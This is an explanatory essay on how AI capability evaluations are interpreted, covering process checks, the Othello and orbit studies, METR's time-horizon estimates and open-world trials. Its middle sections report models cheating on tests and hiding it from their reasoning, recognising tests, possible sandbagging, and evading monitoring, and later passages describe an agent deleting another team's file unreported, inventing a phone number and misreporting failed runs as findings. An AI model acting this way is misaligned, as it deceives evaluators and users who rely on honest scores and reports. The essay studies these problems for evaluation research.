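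The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the transformer may not have been able to work out the masses from positions alone. But distance can be calculated from positions, and three of the five formulas left it out. Vafa and colleagues also cite an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, although its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain the transformer's failure through inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to learn some patterns more easily than others.

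The researchers ran a similar test on networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They gave each network new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. A network that works from the position should treat two games that reach the same position alike, but these networks often didn't. When asked to reconstruct the board, they made mistakes, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. The networks had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to choose a legal move.

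Networks that did better on the test for the underlying rule also did better on questions outside the original task, such as which colour had more pieces on the board. The comparison covered only a few types of network, but it is direct evidence that process checks can help predict performance on tasks that the original test didn't cover.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The working that reasoning models write out before they answer doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, so other process checks are still useful. In one common experiment, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether a model that uses it says so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Some of the working can also contribute nothing to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites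 evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Experimenters can also alter the working and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model adding 27 and 35 has written that 7 + 5 = 12, and an experimenter changes the 12 to 13. If the model now answers 63, it was using that line. If it still answers 62, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake and corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors of this kind and reports that the role of the working depends on the difficulty of the task.

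There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Millière and Rathkopf point to proofs that a transformer cannot solve many problems that require a long sequence of operations unless it writes down intermediate steps. At least some of the working must therefore contribute to the answer on a hard enough question, while on an easy one the model may have the answer before it writes anything, and the working may not contribute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

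Jo and Wilson describe a check that uses a model's written reasoning to predict how changes to the input will affect its answer. If the reasoning says that the model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's low income, raising the income should change the decision, while changing something the reasoning called irrelevant should not. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, but here the model's own explanation determines which edits should matter. Written reasoning is therefore useful as a hypothesis about the model's method, even though an unchecked explanation is weak evidence.

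### Why a process check must be held out

Process checks have the same problem as benchmarks. Once developers train a model to pass a check, or use the check to choose among its outputs, a pass may show only that the model fits the check. Jo and Wilson note that researchers could train models to produce more faithful reasoning by rewarding agreement between explanations and decisions. This might make the explanations more faithful, but the trained model's score on the same measure would no longer be independent evidence of that improvement.

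Such scores can move easily. Dekoninck and colleagues used the methods behind their benchmarks to generate training questions from older papers, then trained a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model's score on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv rose by 10.6 points, while its score on research questions with a definite answer rose by 2.8. It may have become better at recognising false claims in general, or only the kind that this method produces. Testing it on false claims produced by a different method would help to show which.

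Selection can cause trouble even without training. Suppose a marker accepts every valid proof and 5% of invalid ones, and a system keeps writing independent proofs until the marker accepts one. On a problem where half of its attempts are valid, the accepted proof is valid with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

On a harder problem, where only one attempt in a hundred is valid, the probability is

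0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

The same marker grades both problems, but on the harder one the search mostly finds invalid proofs that the marker wrongly accepts. If the system can't solve the problem at all, it will eventually produce an invalid proof that passes. Lean largely avoids this because it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

Something similar happened at the 2026 IMO, where the system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) submitted only proofs that its own selection panel had accepted. The official graders awarded it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Each problem was worth seven points, so the system could have failed to submit a proof for at most one, and at least five of the 12 points it lost came from proofs the panel had accepted.

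The simplest safeguard is to keep the final marks away from the system. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes another set of attempts at the same six problems, in which marking began only after the runs had ended, so the marks could not influence the proofs. A model that had not written the proof audited it, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Developers could use the published marks to improve the next version, so keeping this protection would require new problems or a new check.

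### When the method doesn't matter

If a system gives the right answer in every case a claim covers, it has the claimed capability in any practical sense, whatever its method. Kepler's ellipses were good enough for predicting where a planet would be. Their limits mattered only for calculating forces or explaining the motion. Similarly, the transformer trained on orbits gets the forces wrong, but that is no reason to distrust its predictions of position in the kinds of solar system it was tested on.

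Process checks can also reject a good method because its steps are unfamiliar. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from a person's. A system might add numbers by a method that no school teaches and still handle every new sum. The important question is how widely the method works. Hu and colleagues' map of steps and a strict marking scheme both carry some risk of rejecting unfamiliar methods that work. Dekoninck and colleagues had to revise most of their model-written marking schemes, some of which had excluded even small variations on valid proofs.

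Failures on altered tasks can mislead in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Models that did well on the ordinary alphabet did worse on a shuffled one, and one group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled version also required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without software tools, so they might have failed at the counting rather than the analogy.

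Looking inside a model can even reveal an ability that doesn't show in its answers. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, a network had learned a general method for modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. It still got new sums wrong because answers it had memorised interfered with the method. Further training removed the memorised answers, and its performance improved. Before that training, a test of its answers alone would have missed the method.

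The argument that only outcomes matter is right, but evaluators can seldom show that a system is reliable across a whole task family. They can do without process evidence when the family is small enough to test completely, when they need only an average and can sample at random from the actual work, or when a dependable checker examines every output before anyone uses it. In the last case, a bad method leads to rejected answers but little other harm.

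An accounting firm whose work stays the same from year to year can rely on checking a random sample of the model's entries. If the tax rules are about to change, the firm also needs to know whether the model applies the written rules or reproduces the usual entries. It could change a rate or a threshold in the instructions and see whether the right entries change. If a client has to defend a deduction to the tax office, the reasons for the deduction are part of the work, so the firm would have to check them even if every figure were correct.

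## What does a score mean when a model cheats, recognises the test or holds back?

A score records how a model performed on a test, which reflects its ability only if it did the tasks honestly and as well as it could. Cheating can raise the score above the model's ability, and holding back lowers the score. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, which can raise or lower its score.

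These distortions can also hide one another. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks without cheating. If it deliberately fails 10 of those and passes 15 of the other 40 by cheating, it scores 65%. That is close to the correct 60%, but it includes 15 tasks the model can't do and leaves out 10 that it can.

### Cheating

Cheating here means getting credit for a task in a way that the task's rules or purpose exclude, whether or not the model intends to deceive. A genuine attempt that is wrong but passes faulty software tests isn't cheating.

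*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time in the institute's cybersecurity tests, though none had been prompted to. Stronger models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that how developers train a model strongly influences how much it cheats.

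An attempt to cheat inflates the score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. They know of no successful cheating in those results but can't rule out cases they missed. Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because in AISI's experiments models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

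*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate scores by running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and auditing every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating and were no evidence of the skill the tasks were meant to test. According to Kouremetis, NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. But NIST was analysing old data from other sets of models, and it warns that its detection tool may have missed some cases.

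### METR's time horizon

Cheating had an even larger effect on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

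METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks.

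The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people whose times METR records have little background knowledge of each project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could.

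The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

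### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, but this time it also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
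| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. All three come from the same runs and differ only in how the runs with cheating are treated.

Suppose a model makes n attempts at some tasks, with s honest successes, f honest failures and c attempts in which it cheats. Let q be the share of those c attempts that would have succeeded if the model had worked honestly. Its honest success rate is then

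(s + qc) / n.

Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0, and counting it as success sets q to 1. Discarding the runs sets q to s/(s + f), which assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others. That is doubtful, because cheating is most useful on tasks the model can't solve honestly. If a model makes 60 attempts at long tasks, solves 24 honestly, fails 6 honestly and cheats on 30 that it could not have solved, its honest success rate is 40%. Discarding the 30 gives 24 out of 30, or 80%. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gives the right answer in this example, but the result would be too low for a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved. It would also be too high if some of the cheating went undetected.

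For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also removed all the data on several informative long tasks, and METR had few long tasks to begin with. In January 2026 METR had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

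On the curve with b at 1, a model with a 270-hour horizon would succeed on 94% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 540-hour horizon would succeed on 97%. Five tasks are too few to detect a three-point difference, so an estimate above 270 hours depends mostly on the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks.

Long horizons would be uncertain even without cheating. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks, and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

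The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast horizons grow.

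METR has since added much longer tasks, and in November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. On that trend, a model released three months before one with a 40-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 22 hours. This is only a rough guide to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tasks have changed, but it makes a 270-hour horizon look very unlikely.

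### Cheating varies with the model and the situation

Cheating can distort rankings as well as scores, because some models cheat much more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Comparing those two models on a benchmark without reviewing their runs could be very misleading.

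Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The agent's user would want to know about the deletion, but it would raise a benchmark score only if the checker measured nothing but free space. The results also cover only 25 scenarios, however many times Gray Swan repeats each one, so a low cheating rate may not hold in other situations.

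There is good evidence that a model's situation affects how often it cheats. In Kouremetis's study, a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more in response to it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

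The effect also carried over to new tasks. On a fresh problem with no examples in view, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A cheating rate, like any other score, is therefore an average under particular conditions. METR likewise suspects that the wording of its prompts and tasks affected the rates it observed.

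### Recognising the test

A model may infer that it is being tested from artificial details, such as an invented company or an unusually neat goal. In a test of ability, this could raise the score if the model looks for the answer the examiner probably wants, or lower it if the model holds back. In a test of behaviour, including one for cheating, a model that recognises the test would probably look better behaved than it is in ordinary use.

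According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was in a test. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so. METR saw the same model reason about its test environment a good deal, so it had certainly not stopped recognising tests.

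METR found the model's cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour. This suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, neither a high rate of misbehaviour nor a low one can show whether a model is safe. Gray Swan's figure of 0.8% most likely means that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats, but the figure alone can't rule out that the model behaves well only in tests. METR thinks that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

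Evaluators can reduce the problem by making the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI does this by having a new model respond to real conversations that users had with an earlier model. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, evaluators need about 1,200 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so a short test would often find none.

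### Holding back

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the most worrying distortion in tests for dangerous abilities, because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model that holds back isn't trying, so its failures are weak evidence of what it can or can't do.

Evaluators have looked for signs that models are holding back in their written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also gave METR more confidence that the evaluation results weren't misleading.

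AISI's later findings make such reviews less convincing. If models can cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, they might also be able to hold back without mentioning it. But failing a long task convincingly on purpose may take planning, and a model is more likely to need written reasoning for a complicated plan than for a single action.

Evaluators can also look for signs of holding back in the scores. A model might do worse than a weaker predecessor, or fail easy items while solving harder ones that need the same skill. A badly designed test could produce either pattern, so neither proves that the model held back. If a little training on the task then raised the score sharply, the evaluator would know that the first score was too low, but not whether the model had been holding back, had misunderstood the format or had learned something new.

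### Elicitation

Most low scores have more ordinary causes than a model holding back. The model may lack a tool it needs, reach its token limit or misread the instructions. Good elicitation removes these obstacles before the evaluator draws conclusions from a failure.

METR uses a small set of development tasks to choose a harness that suits the model and to fix problems unrelated to ability. It then runs the model on a larger set of held-out tasks and checks that the model had a large enough budget.

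The choice of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Tuning can also affect scores a great deal. One base model nearly caught up with its fine-tuned versions after it was given the same amount of practice.

The budget includes the number of attempts, since even an unreliable model may succeed if it can keep trying. Extra attempts help someone who can check each result or tolerate failed attempts, but not someone who must act on the first answer.

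The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on the claim. A company choosing a model wants to know how well it will work with the prompts and tools its staff will use. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability has to consider what a determined and well-funded attacker could get out of the model, which may take much more work than an ordinary user would do.

### Showing that a capability is present or absent

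On the conditional account of ability, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some suitable set of conditions. An evaluator can show that the capability is present by finding one such set, but showing that it is absent means establishing that the model would fail under every suitable set, including prompts and tools that nobody has tried.

AISI's hardest cybersecurity exercise, a simulated attack on a well-defended company network, gives examples of both kinds of evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If those successes were legitimate, they show that the model can carry out such an attack in that setting, and no later failure with a worse prompt would change that. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, which is much weaker evidence that it can't. Twelve failures in twelve independent,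 comparable tests would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%, and they wouldn't show how the model would perform with a better harness. Some failures are also unrelated to the model. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

One verified success, like one machine-checked proof, shows that a model can do something but not that it does so reliably. For a dangerous ability, one success may be all that matters, because an attacker can keep trying. The verification has to include a check for cheating, because a model that cheats its way through a cybersecurity test hasn't demonstrated the intended skill, though it may have demonstrated a different one that is also worrying.

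Developers make the harder kind of claim when they argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for such abilities. In November 2026, the company published a report called a system card alongside GPT-6.2. The card assesses biological, cyber and self-improvement threats and then covers safeguards, as the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), show. Safeguards matter most where a developer can't argue that the ability is absent.

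METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how evaluators can argue that a model lacks a capability without having a reliable score. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the results on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The argument also assumes that the best existing models were well short of automating AI research. If they were, METR could reach its conclusion without knowing whether the model's time horizon was 11 hours or 40.

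OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning, advice on setting up the harness, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. These made it less likely that refusals or a poor setup had hidden an ability. But the other benchmark results came from OpenAI, and a trend in earlier models may not hold for a new one. If the model had held back on everything, its scores on the other benchmarks would have been too low as well. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

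An evaluator can make a more direct case by showing that a model fails at something the dangerous activity requires. One task in METR's November tests was to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If AI research depends on work like this, models that can't do it can't yet automate the research completely, unless better elicitation would change the result. They could still speed it up a great deal while people do the parts that models can't. A METR study from earlier in November suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

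## Do trials on real work come closer to measuring capability?

A company that wants to know whether a model can do a job could give it the job. The company would then have much less need to argue about whether the test resembles the work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach, which they call open-world evaluation, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Researchers give an AI agent one long task, or a few, in a real or realistic setting. They help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, then study the record of what it did.

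### How benchmarks miss in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do. Automatic grading requires a precisely specified task, and developers can train a model on any task specified that precisely. Some software platforms are now used for both testing and training. Benchmarks also leave out much of what complicates real work, such as vague requests.

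On the other hand, an agent may fail a benchmark task because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A person could solve it in seconds, but it isn't practical to have someone step in on hundreds of tasks. Benchmark budgets are also too small for hundreds of expensive tasks. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

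A benchmark estimates an agent's average performance on a modest budget, whereas an open-world evaluation is meant to find the best an agent can do with a larger budget and some help. Kapoor and colleagues care about the best case because it can give early warning of abilities that agents now show only under favourable conditions but that may soon be routine.

They use five dimensions to classify evaluations.

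| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed-off test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only during set-up | Allowed when an obstacle is incidental |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close study of the agent's logs |

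No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Carlini's agents worked in a sealed-off environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still include the project because it was one long task that people studied closely.

### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started a series of these trials called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Earlier tests had shown that agents could write code, so the researchers were more interested in whether this one could obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers.

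The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a freely available harness. It had its own virtual Mac, with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, OpenClaw crashed once, and Apple blocks automated clicks on some security dialogs. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. When a team member suggested reusing them, the agent searched its files, found a stored key that also worked, and carried on.

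The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, which raised the bill considerably. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to cheaper helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

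The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number required by Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, which the outcome alone did not reveal. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. They had also told it that this was an evaluation. They argue that this matters little in a test of ability, since an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That is fair for the app, but the invented phone number suggests that the terms of a test can still affect how an agent succeeds.

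One success doesn't establish reliability, and because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the trial didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. Apple's approval is also an imperfect check. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have obvious formatting errors. The approval correctly showed that an agent can get an app into the store, but it was arguably a false pass for the claim that an agent can make an app of professional quality.

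### What a report on a trial should include

Because of that ambiguity, Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to state exactly which capability they are measuring and what a success would imply. Carlini's compiler could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests. But its code was less efficient than the code produced by GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Admirers compared the result with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with the work of a good compiler engineer. Both groups could be right, because nobody had stated in advance what the compiler was meant to demonstrate.

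They make five other recommendations. Evaluators should record every human intervention and the reason for it, since readers may disagree about what counts as incidental. They should analyse and publish the agent's logs so that others can check the analysis. They should have a second agent monitor the first in real time; such monitoring might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. They should do dry runs before the main trial; the app team did two and fixed several faults. They should also report costs, because an agent that fails with $100 may succeed with $10,000.

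### Two research questions

CRUX has since completed several experiments, according to Princeton University, where some of its leaders work. One tested whether agents can do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data reaching a certain kind of model. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

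This design avoids several problems with earlier tests, because the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. But when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, which again leaves the number of attempts unreported.

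The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that this kind of detector could not work. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

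Two rejections are weak statistical evidence, compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Most of the evidence comes from how the agents failed. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, produced many of the same faults. That makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them, although the second agent managed its budget quite differently, spending nearly all of it in just over two days.

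The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the trial's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Before sharing any results, they asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised few people. But nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

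The trial also required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed them towards presenting a failure as a finding. The result may not hold for today's models either. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test the strongest Claude model available at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

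### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has run trials that are closer to a benchmark, using its staff's regular tasks. In the first, in February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three pieces of his own work, and the AI systems failed at all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

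Each task has a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements its work met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65%.

Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A reader who missed the mistake would have been worse off than with no report, however many other requirements it met.

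A model can also have a high average score but few complete successes. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 on only 36% of attempts.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which tested newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, much like the agents in the CRUX trial.

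The result depends on the standard used and on which tasks remain in the test. Two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In October, Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but makes it more likely that no model will pass any task.

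### Predicting work from scores

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index did not predict the 17-point gap between them. This is a failure of criterion validity for this comparison, but the index could still be useful for predicting work. An index might separate strong models from weak ones even if it can't rank the few at the top, just as height predicts weight quite well across a whole population but barely helps to tell which of two equally tall people is heavier.

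One number can also hide different strengths. Lee compares two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. The two tied on Epoch's October work test, but an employer with more coding to do than Epoch might have found a clear difference.

The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November round used 11 tasks, as the October one did, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about zero to 34 points. That interval would apply only to tasks like Epoch's. Epoch, a research organisation, chose the tasks and set the standard, and a model that can't match its house style for graphics might still suit another employer well.

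The same two models ranked in the opposite order on GDPx, another test of professional work. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, contains 206 tasks made with 14 specialist partners in areas such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced AI to matter less. They also criticise OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, for choosing its fields by their share of the economy.

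Each choice suits a different question. Someone estimating the effect of AI on all jobs would want ordinary jobs included, while an investor in the most expensive models might not. The results of tests on real work, like benchmark scores, therefore depend on which tasks are selected.

### Expert graders, automatic graders and harnesses

The same tasks can also give different kinds of evidence depending on who grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval for experts to grade by hand, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, which a language model grades. They consider the original close to an open-world evaluation and the automated version much more like an ordinary benchmark. A reader who sees a "GDPval score" needs to know which version it came from.

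Automatic grading is cheap and easy to repeat for each new model, but models can be poor judges of open-ended work. In Epoch's November test, they preferred their own output to better work by people. In the CRUX research trial, the agents' built-in AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the human authors rejected outright. It raised many of the same criticisms but listed the serious ones among numerous minor points, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

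Even the AI reviewer's consistent rejections are hard to interpret, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues would have needed some good papers to find out whether it could recognise good research. Checking GDPval-AA's automatic grader would also require both strong and weak work.

ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, tests everyday office and household tasks on a much larger scale. 張 (2026) reports in *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* that the benchmark's designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised records of people using AI. Each of the 90 scored tasks gives the agent a short request, typically 43 words, and a simulated workspace of about 188 files. The files include emails, receipts, out-of-date records and sometimes phishing attempts, and the agent has to work out what is relevant and what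 is private.

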